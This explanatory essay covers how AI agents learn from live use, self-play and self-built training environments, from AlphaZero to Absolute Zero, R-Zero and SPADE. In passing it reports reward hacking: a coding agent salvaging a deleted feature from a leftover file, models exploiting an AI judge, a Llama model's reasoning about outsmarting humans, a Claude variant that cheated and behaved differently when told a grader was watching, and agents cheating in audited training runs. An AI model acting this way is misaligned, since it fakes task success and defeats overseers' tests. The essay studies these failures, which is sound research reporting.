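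Long tasks also make it hard to tell which actions led to the result, a problem known as credit assignment. An episode of Composer's training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake barely affects the final reward, so training does little to correct it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial solution. At the point of the mistake, Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This works well when the mistake is easy to identify, but it would be much harder to write a useful hint for a design decision that causes trouble 200 steps later.

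Jackson and colleagues expect user feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for hours, but also clearer, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

An agent can do permanent damage, for example by deleting the wrong files on a user's computer. Reinforcement learning makes this risk hard to avoid, because an agent has to try uncertain actions to find out which ones work. Xiao and colleagues limited where the robot arms could move and how hard the grippers could squeeze, so that a bad attempt would stall instead of breaking something. In the laboratory, a coding error by GPT-5 once filled a plate with mixtures of just two sugars, which wasted little more than the plate. These loops work partly because their failures do little damage, so they provide little evidence that an agent could learn surgery or run a power grid by trial and error.

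Real conditions also change during training. Friction varies between robots and from one trial to the next. At Ginkgo, some reactions ran for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, so a mixture might have done better only because it had more time. Programmers who get used to an AI's suggestions may also accept them more readily, or check them less carefully, even if the suggestions are no better.

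Training on data from live products also raises a privacy problem, because the sessions that provide good training data may contain confidential code. A company can delete a stored record, but it can't easily remove its influence from a model's billions of weights. Companies may also use the data to build products that users didn't have in mind. Cursor reports that Grok 4.5, a general model built jointly with SpaceXAI, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and software tools.

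### Forgetting old skills

Continued training can destroy skills a model already has, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, and training on new data changes them in whatever way helps with that data, even if this harms skills the data doesn't exercise. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involved adding one. When they then taught it sums that involved adding two, it soon got the earlier ones wrong. The Amazon model whose coding gains disappeared after two further training stages may be a mild modern example.

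A model trained on live use can lose skills because users decide what it practices. If hardly anyone uses an old programming language for a few weeks, updates could weaken the model's command of it without prompting complaints. Cursor tests every version of Composer before release, but tests detect losses only in the skills they cover. Developers can also keep old examples in the training data, as ENPIRE's reinforcement-learning system does by mixing stored demonstrations into each batch.

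An agent that learns only through written notes avoids this kind of forgetting because its weights don't change, but its improvement is limited by how well a fixed model can use the notes. The long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton propose would test these remedies much more severely than ENPIRE's runs of a few hours.

### Why developers still build replicas

Because of these difficulties, developers train most coding agents in replicas, which are software environments built to resemble the ones users work in. Developers can reset a replica to exactly the same state, which GRPO requires to compare several attempts at one task, and can include tests that produce a reward within minutes. When Composer began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor could add harder ones. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, including some that an agent helped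 make.

Coding environments are unusually easy to simulate. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments have worked very well, and that simulating the physical world for robots is much harder. The hardest part of a coding agent's environment to simulate is the programmer who instructs the agent, oversees its work and changes its direction. Developers can train models to imitate users, but those models introduce errors. Cursor's main reason for adding live training is to avoid these errors.

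An imperfect replica can also teach the wrong skill. Cursor makes some tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking the agent to rebuild it. In one case, Composer 2.5 recovered part of a deleted feature from a leftover temporary file. That earns a reward in training but doesn't help when a user asks for a new feature. A model may also behave differently if it can recognize a replica. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says replicas have to match a user's computer as closely as possible because the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake.

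The evidence on how well skills transfer from replicas to real environments is patchy. Coding is the most favorable case, since Composer trained mainly in replicas and became useful to real programmers. Live training then improved the two measures of user satisfaction by only 2% to 3%. Perhaps Composer had already learned most of what mattered in the replicas, or perhaps users' reactions were too noisy for it to learn much more. We can't tell which from Cursor's trial.

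The gap is larger for robots. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested could write a controller for Push-T in a simulator, but two of them failed on the physical version. This shows that the physical task was harder to learn, not that a skill learned in simulation failed to transfer. Xiao and colleagues also report a strategy that did transfer. An agent found in a simulator that a robot did better if it moved its gripper above an object before trying to grasp it, and the same strategy worked on a physical robot that had to pick up scissors.

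Results can fail to transfer even between two real settings. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per liter in a small tube, but only 0.29 in the tiny wells where most of the search took place. Another mixture had the same yield in tubes and produced 0.72 in the wells, although that figure varied widely between repeats. Smith and colleagues think differences in oxygen supply are the likely cause. If they had relied on the wells alone, they would have ranked the cheapest mixture far below the other.

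## What has self-play shown, from board games to language models?

Self-play avoids many of the obstacles that make real environments hard to learn from. A program can play millions of games against a copy of itself in a few days, and its losses harm no one. In board games, this has produced programs far stronger than any human player. Since 2025, researchers have applied the idea to language models, which write problems for themselves and try to solve them. This has raised the models' scores, sometimes by more than training on human-written problems did. But these models had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and researchers disagree about how much self-play adds.

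### Learning Go from the rules alone

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had started by imitating human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the program that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). After about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, it played chess better than Stockfish, a leading chess program.

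Both programs combine a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each move $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and estimates the final result, $v$. The program then looks ahead, using the network to decide which continuations are worth examining, and arrives at a better set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. It plays the game to the end and records the result, $z$, as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training minimizes

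$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The other term pulls the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search raised it to 60%, training raises the probability the network gives that move before searching. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves, so the program can learn moves that neither it nor any person would have chosen at the start.

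A program that plays a copy of itself always faces an equally strong opponent, so it wins about half its games. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can't tell better moves from worse ones, just as an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always fails. As the program improves, so does the copy, and the games get harder at the right pace without anyone designing lessons. AlphaGo Zero added a safeguard: a new version replaced the current one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaZero dropped the safeguard and played its latest version.

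Board games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a program can work out what would follow from a move without playing it. A game takes little compute, so a program can play millions. The winner is clear, and winning is the whole purpose of the game, which leaves little room for reward hacking. Most useful work lacks at least one of these features. For example, a program can't calculate how a customer will react to a proposal, and two experts may disagree about whether the proposal was good.

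### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even in Go, self-play left large gaps in a program's play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a public program that also learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. Its best-known tactic is to get KataGo to link its stones in a large ring and then capture the whole ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late.

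The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and expert players learned to use it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

A perfect Go strategy would have no such weakness, but Go has far more positions than a program can visit, and self-play improves a program mainly in the positions its copies tend to reach. KataGo's copies rarely played in the way that exposes the ring, so KataGo had little practice defending it. A program's average strength against similar opponents is therefore poor evidence that it will play reliably against an unusual one. The same concern applies to an agent that trains on tasks it invented, especially if it will later face people looking for its weaknesses.

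### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaProof, a system that Silver and Sutton cite, extended AlphaZero's method from games to mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Its environment is Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At each step, AlphaProof observes what it has assumed and what remains to be proved, then proposes a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one logical step. Lean either carries out the command or rejects it.

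AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so short proofs score best. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. A proof that takes two steps and then splits into branches of three and seven steps scores −9. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search uses those suggestions to explore possible proofs.

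AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate human proofs, from which Hubert and colleagues extracted some 300,000 examples, each pairing a situation in a proof with the tactic a person had used there.

AlphaProof needed a supply of problems to get from about 100,000 human proofs to 100 million of its own. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no such starting position, so the team took about a million problems written by people in ordinary language and used a language model to translate them into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the meaning, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements. It chose at random which to attempt, Lean checked the result, and the network learned from the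 successes. This training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

AlphaProof's main loop is closer to solitary practice than to self-play, since it has no opponent and people wrote the original problems. When AlphaProof can't solve a problem, its training comes closer to a self-generated curriculum. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on those before returning to the original. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, this raised the share it solved from 43.7% to 58.3%, using up to 500 chip-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems after two to three days of such training on each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the contest problems into Lean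 by hand.

### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do without the human problems too. They used one language model as both proposer and solver, with a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, as the verifier. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model can practice three kinds of reasoning on it:

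- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
- In induction, it sees a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. Python then tests the program on pairs that the solver has not seen.

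A round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer looks at several earlier exercises and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. It rejects the exercise if the program crashes, uses software packages that could damage the machine, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the exercise, so no person has to supply an answer.
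3. The solver attempts each exercise several times, and its average success rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. Python checks the solver's answers, and a correct one earns a reward of 1.
5. The model's weights change in response to both sets of rewards. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of exercise, which gives six separate averages.

If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate, the proposer receives

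$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An exercise receives no reward if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise, harder exercises receive more reward. Badly formatted responses and invalid exercises receive a penalty. The process started from a single program that returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without it.

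On standard sets of programming and mathematics problems, training raised the average score of Alibaba's code-specialized Qwen models from 35.0 to 40.7 for the model with 3 billion weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 for the one with 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for the one with 14 billion. Larger models gained more. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every training exercise had been about code. The largest model gained 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.6 in programming.

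Absolute Zero's best 7-billion-weight model also scored 1.8 points higher than the strongest rival trained on human-written problems. But this comparison overstates the benefit of self-play, because the two began from different starting models. When Absolute Zero started from the same general model as that rival, it scored 46.8 and the rival scored 48.6. Among models that started from the code version, Absolute Zero scored well above the others. In this experiment, self-made exercises were competitive with human-written ones but not consistently better.

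Training the model to propose exercises mattered less than one might expect. Training it only to solve them lowered the average by 1.4 points, while dropping two of the three kinds of exercise lowered it by 3.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues also report what they call an "uh-oh moment". A model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several worrying passages like this from that model and concluded that such training still needs human oversight. The sentence is weak evidence of a hostile goal. A proposer earns the most reward from exercises that the solver usually fails, so the model may only have been describing its job in exaggerated terms. Still, nobody had asked for such reasoning, and people have fewer chances to notice it when they don't write the tasks themselves.

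### How hard should a self-made task be?

Absolute Zero can check answers by running code. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that verifier as well. They made two copies of a language model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward, before a penalty for writing similar problems, is

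$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Suppose a solver gives the correct answer in 5 of 8 attempts, so that its success rate is 0.625. Absolute Zero gives the proposer 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. R-Zero gives 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75, because the answers are fairly evenly split. The formulas differ most for tasks that the solver nearly always fails:

| Attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero, if this many are correct | R-Zero, if this many match the most common answer |
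|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's formula seems the better guide to what a solver can learn from, since training on groups of attempts works best when about half succeed. But the formula measures agreement, not correctness. If five of the eight answers are the same wrong number, the challenger still receives 0.75, and the solver learns to give that wrong number more often. *R-Zero* reduces this risk by keeping only problems on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, since widely scattered answers often mean that the problem makes no sense. With this filter, a 4-billion-weight model averaged 31.2 on general reasoning. Without it, the average was 26.7, barely above the untrained model's 26.3.

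In mathematics, that model's average rose from 42.6 to 49.9, and an 8-billion-weight model's rose from 48.6 to 53.7. These figures come from the main results table; the abstract reports a lower gain of 6.5 points for the smaller model. Two models from another family, with 3 and 8 billion weights, gained only two to three points. Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on problems from a challenger that had not been trained to write them. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, this alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. Scores improved for only a few rounds, then began to fall.

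Neither formula measures whether a task teaches anything useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes this objection for agents that use tools. A solver could be as uncertain about an ambiguous question as about a profound one, and its uncertainty doesn't show whether the problem calls for a tool or would help it learn to use one.

### Planting bugs in real programs

Other researchers kept the proposer and solver but gave the proposer human material to work from. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model with 32 billion weights alternates between planting bugs in existing software projects and fixing them.

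As the bug planter, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and then damages the code, for instance by deleting a substantial part or undoing an old change. It also weakens the tests so they no longer detect the damage. Automatic checks then confirm that the bug is real. One check restores the altered files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file was not part of the bug, and the system rejects the attempt.

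As the bug fixer, the model receives the damaged project and the test changes in reverse, which specify what the repaired program must do. It succeeds if the original tests pass. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug to fix. The researchers delete the project's stored history so that the model can't look up the original code.

The self-play model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems. Wei and colleagues compared it with the same model trained on the same projects but with bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and self-play never did.

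When the researchers asked the proposer only for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Training only on a stored collection of earlier bugs was also worse than continuing to generate new ones. But rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty was barely better than rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach a model what makes a bug hard. This result and the small effect of training the proposer in Absolute Zero suggest that a steady supply of new, valid tasks may matter more than a reward based on their difficulty.

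### Questions from documents, with and without checkable answers

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about difficulty. In their system, a model acting as challenger reads a document and writes a question whose answer comes from it. The same model then tries to answer without seeing the document. Given a passage about the solar system early in training, the challenger asked for the Moon's diameter. Given the same passage much later, it asked how far a planet would be from its star if a moon of a given size and distance caused perfect eclipses. Answering the later question requires understanding how size and distance are related.

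The challenger's reward is highest when half the answers are correct. Liu and colleagues tried several reward formulas in their own system, starting from a model with 4 billion weights. The average score was 44.9 with their formula, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. So the choice of reward formula can matter a good deal, at least when a proposer works from documents and could easily write questions that are far too simple or too hard.

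They also ran the complete methods on four models, with the same tests for each. These are the average scores in mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

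SPICE did best on all four, although the comparison comes from its own paper. It also beat training on questions from a fixed challenger with 32 billion weights, so a small challenger that adapts to its solver can be more useful than a larger one that doesn't. The narrow gap between R-Zero and Absolute Zero is more surprising, because it means that running code gave little advantage over a majority vote. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-improvement is strongest where the verifier is strongest. Wrong majority votes probably do more damage in longer runs, as the model keeps learning from its own mistakes.

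All these systems need answers that a program can check. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to tasks such as research reports, plans and creative writing. A challenger writes a task based on a Wikipedia article, and a solver searches for information and responds. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the article, writes a list of criteria and decides whether the response meets each one. A response that meets three of five criteria scores 0.6. The challenger's reward for difficulty is highest when the average score for the task is 0.5, and it is 0.8 when the average is 0.6.

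Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved on eight sets of such tasks, as graded by a separate OpenAI model. Their average scores rose from 24.4 to 34.8, 37.7 to 43.1 and 30.7 to 38.5. When trained instead on about 9,000 selected prompts, with criteria written by stronger AI models, the same models scored 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0. Training on self-made tasks therefore worked better for two models and slightly worse for the third.

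Both roles exploited the judge. Without checks on its tasks, the challenger wrote generic ones unrelated to the article. The solver wrote longer and longer answers, which the judge tended to favor, until Kwan and colleagues added a length penalty. The separate OpenAI grader makes it less likely that the models only learned to match their own judge's preferences, but it is also a language model and may share some of them. The gains also came partly from better searching, which is useful but different from better writing or planning.

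### Is it really "zero data"?

*Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* both have "zero data" in their full titles. The phrase is accurate only for the self-play stage, for which people supplied no problems or answers. The starting models had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, mostly written by people, including mathematics, code and explanations of how to solve problems. People also chose the kinds of exercises, the instructions and the reward. The phrase fits AlphaZero much better because its network began with random weights, although people gave it the rules and designed the search.

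A model's earlier training affects how much it gains from self-play. In Absolute Zero, the Qwen model specialized for code started behind the general Qwen model in mathematics (23.9 against 27.5) but finished slightly ahead (39.1 against 38.4). The weaker Llama model gained only 3.2 points overall, slightly less than it gained from training on human-written problems.

Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside material can't add knowledge beyond the rules of its environment and what the model already knows. In their example, a person learning only from a Python interpreter might master every detail of the language but would never find out what real programs contain. This limit is serious only for some subjects. AlphaZero needed only the rules of chess because everything about good chess follows from them. The side effects of a drug don't follow from the rules of Python, so a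 model can't discover them by writing programming exercises for itself.

Documents and software projects get around this limit by supplying new information, though mostly from people. In one test of SPICE, a model's score rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without them. Because the model improved considerably even without documents, the test supports a weaker conclusion than Liu and colleagues' claim that self-play without outside material "inevitably" levels off or collapses.

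Zhao and colleagues end by welcoming Silver and Sutton's "era of experience", but a Python interpreter is a very small part of the world.

### New ability or better use of old ability?

A model that answers more questions correctly after self-play may have learned something new or become more reliable at something it could already do. The difference matters for the case for open-ended self-improvement because gains in reliability should run out once the model usually does what it could previously do only on a lucky attempt. New abilities could help it with harder tasks, which could lead to further abilities.

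To test whether training adds new abilities, researchers can give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts already has the ability in some form. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the untrained models solved more of the problems. This suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely, and even eliminated some of them.

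R-Zero supports the same explanation most clearly. Its solver's only training signal is its own most common answer to each problem. If the solver gives the right answer 60% of the time, the majority will usually be right, and training can push that rate towards 100%. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training pushes it towards the wrong answer. A model trained this way might still combine things it knows in ways that help with new problems, but nothing outside the model can correct its mistakes.

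Some of the gains are even more superficial. The smallest model in the SPICE comparison initially scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four choices each. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to answer in a form that could be graded. After training, it scored 26.8%, about the same as guessing. That rise accounts for about 2 points of the model's 10.5-point average gain.

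The way researchers ask the questions can also change the measured gain. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Huang and colleagues measured a score of 87.8 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before R-Zero training and 92.1 after. Liu and colleagues measured 72.6 and 90.5 for the same model. R-Zero therefore seems to add about 4 points in one evaluation and 18 in the other, and much of the larger gain probably comes from the model learning how to present its answers.

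Better evidence for new ability comes from outside language-model self-play. AlphaZero started with random moves, so practically all its skill came from training. AlphaProof began with human knowledge, but Hubert and colleagues compared versions from different stages of its training, each with different amounts of search. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a small search. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search, which is hard to explain if training had only made the same proofs easier to find.

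The main results for Absolute Zero, self-play SWE-RL and SPICE can't settle the question for language models, because they measure how often a model succeeds, not what it could solve with many attempts. Self-play SWE-RL's bug-fixing result is the most promising of the three, since real software contains information the model may not have had, and tests can correct its mistakes. The length of training may matter too. The R-Zero scores come from 45 training steps, and SCOPE trained each solver for 60, whereas AlphaProof's main training took 80,000 chip-days. Runs as short as R-Zero's and SCOPE's may bring out what a model already knows but end well before it can learn anything new.

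## Can agents build the training of other agents?

The self-play systems described so far mostly wrote single exercises, each with a checkable answer. An agent that works through many steps needs a whole environment to practice in. To teach an agent to handle airline bookings, for example, an AI system must supply a database of flights and passengers, tools for changing it, and a task, such as moving a passenger to a later flight. It also needs a way to reset the database so that every attempt starts from the same place, and a verifier that inspects the database afterwards. The task must be neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

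*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways of building such a world automatically. An AI system can write it as a program with explicit rules, or a neural network called a world model can generate it by predicting what happens after each action. A program gives more dependable feedback, while a world model can produce an almost unlimited variety of scenes.

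### POET's obstacle courses

An early attempt to automate part of this was POET, the system mentioned above whose novelty would eventually run out. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET starts with one walker on an easy course. Each walker practices on its own course, and from time to time the program goes through a cycle:

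1. **Mutate:** it copies courses that their walkers already handle well and changes the copies slightly, for instance by widening a gap.
2. **Filter:** it tests walkers on the new courses and discards those that are too easy or too hard. Among the rest, it prefers the ones least like earlier courses.
3. **Transfer:** it tries walkers on one another's courses, and a visitor that does better than the resident replaces it.

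Transfer explains much of POET's success. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on one knee. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them, and when POET moved that descendant back to flat ground, it beat the original walker. Wang and colleagues also found that walkers trained directly on some of the hardest courses failed to learn them. These results support the stepping-stone argument better than the maze does, because POET found the intermediate courses itself.

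POET built only part of the training, however. People set the task, the reward and the kinds of obstacle, and the program varied the terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020) widened the range of terrain by using small neural networks to generate it, but the only task was still walking.

### Generated worlds and generated tasks

Google DeepMind has automated more of the training process. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, built on the company's Gemini model, that follows instructions in 3D video games. To help the agent improve itself, a separate Gemini model looks at the current scene and sets a task the agent can probably achieve. Gemini also scores the attempt, and the agent trains on the scored experience. The researchers ran this loop in existing games and in worlds from Genie 3, a world model that turns a text description into a scene the agent can explore, so in those worlds AI models supply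 the environment as well as the tasks and rewards.

The reward is the weak part, because Gemini has to judge success from what it sees. A program can look up whether a passenger's booking changed, but a generated scene has no such record. The score comes after the action, as a grounded reward does, but it is still a model's judgment. The agent and its judge also come from the same family of models, so they may make the same mistakes. When Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3 in August 2025, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, which also ruled out long tasks. *SIMA 2* presents its results as initial steps.

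An agent can also look for existing training material. *ASH* describes an agent that plays the video game Pokémon Emerald. When it gets stuck, it finds relevant human-recorded videos on the internet by itself and learns from them. It kept progressing for hours, while the systems it was compared with stalled within minutes.

Agent0, which researchers at the University of North Carolina and elsewhere published in 2025, works with text instead of scenes. It starts with two copies of one language model. A curriculum agent writes problems, and an executor agent solves them using a Python interpreter. The curriculum agent gets a higher reward when the executor's answers to the same problem differ and when the executor uses the interpreter, so the problems should come to depend more on tools as the executor gets better at using them. An Alibaba model with 8 billion weights improved by 18% in mathematics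 and 24% in general reasoning. As in R-Zero, the executor's most common answer counts as correct, so training can reinforce a mistake the executor makes often. Agent0 generates tasks at a suitable difficulty, but people supply the interpreter, which is the only environment the executor acts in.

### SPADE: environments written as programs

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as both designer and agent, alternating between the two roles. As designer, the model writes the whole environment as a Python program, with one function that starts a new episode and another that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. The program therefore contains the world, the task, the reset and the verifier. As agent, the model tries to solve the environment it has written.

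To find out whether an environment can teach anything, SPADE uses hints. The designer writes a short hint for each environment, describing the key idea without giving the answer. The agent then makes 16 attempts with the hint and 16 without it. If $\bar r_A(e)$ is its average reward in environment $e$ and $\bar r_A(e \mid h)$ is its average with hint $h$, the designer's basic reward is

$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e)$$

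In a puzzle about audio settings, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the designer's reward was the difference, 0.35. The reward is close to zero for an environment that the agent has mastered, and for one that is impossible or broken, because the hint barely changes the agent's score in either case. Absolute Zero's formula is worse at distinguishing hard tasks from impossible or broken ones, since it gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver nearly always fails.

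A large gap doesn't always mean that a puzzle is useful for training. In another puzzle, the agent averaged 0 without the hint and 1 with it. That is the largest possible gap, but an agent that never succeeds unaided has no successes to learn from. A designer could produce the same gap by hiding an arbitrary secret that the agent can find only with the hint. Liu and colleagues therefore give the gap a weight of 0.4 in the final reward. The other 0.6 depends on difficulty and is highest when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its unaided attempts.

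The designer also gets material from outside. Each round it reads passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, and it sees earlier environments that produced large gaps. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on games made this way and tested it on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. They compared it with versions that lacked parts of the system and with training on fixed sets of environments:

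| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| 400 environments engineered by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory or any training of the designer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

A 30-billion-weight model did better when trained on environments it had adapted to itself than on a fixed set from the much stronger GPT-5.5. Similarly, SPICE's small adaptive challenger had beaten a larger fixed one. In the worst version, where nothing steered the designer, self-made environments left the model almost ten points below where it started.

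The average makes the improvement look broader than it was. About four-fifths of the gain came from four sets of logic and procedural puzzles, the tests most like the training games. Scores on two mathematics contests rose by about one point each. For the two smaller models that Liu and colleagues trained, the human-engineered environments improved contest mathematics scores more than SPADE did. The same method worked well for tool use, where the designer writes simulated databases much like the airline example. The large model's score on one tool-use test of multi-step tasks rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

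### How many environments are usable, and who checks them?

Even late in training, only about eight of the 24 environments in each SPADE round were learnable, which Liu and colleagues define as the agent winning between 20% and 80% of the time. The others were invalid, too easy or too hard. This rate is acceptable when a failed environment wastes only some computing time, but it would be very poor if people had to review each environment or if mistakes damaged real equipment.

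Without the documents, the designer's environments were far less varied. It wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and by one measure of variety, this version produced only 4 effectively different environments per hundred, compared with 68 for full SPADE.

Checking the quality of generated environments is harder than counting them. SPADE automatically rejects a game that has faulty syntax or won't run. For tool-use environments, it also checks that every success test behaves the same after a reset, and a language model checks that the available tools can satisfy each test. But a program can run without errors and still reward the wrong thing. The software-project pipeline described earlier had a stronger safeguard, because it tested each task's verifier on a known solution. SPADE has no known solutions to use this way, although success with a hint at least suggests that a task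 is possible. Li and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done little work on measuring its variety, complexity or resemblance to the real world.

Models trained with faulty verifiers learn bad habits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. It still refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that a grader was watching. The damage was fairly narrow, but safety tests are harder to trust when a model behaves differently on graded tasks.

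In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents designed training for other models to fix ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), the agents read the literature, generated training data and trained a target model, and a separate evaluator scored the result. In the largest test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Its best method used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the model's initial score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full process.

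That is strong evidence that agents can design useful training, at least as measured by an automated audit of known faults. But such agents need checks at more than one stage. In the study, a later examination found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, although another agent had reviewed each proposal's code in advance to block it. In some of those runs, the agent designing the training had repeated a method until random variation produced a good score.

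### Would better environments speed up progress?

If AI systems can write environments, they could increase the supply much faster than people can. Whether that would speed up AI progress depends on how short of good environments developers are now. Liu and colleagues report that large laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on environments.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that better reinforcement learning environments would keep AI progress on its existing trend rather than accelerate it. He disputes a popular argument that AI would leap ahead once companies bought good environments, because training had so far relied on poor ones. Greenblatt expects better environments to drive a substantial part of future progress, but thinks they drove much of the past progress too. In his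 view, the existing trend already depends on a series of such improvements, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people who make it.

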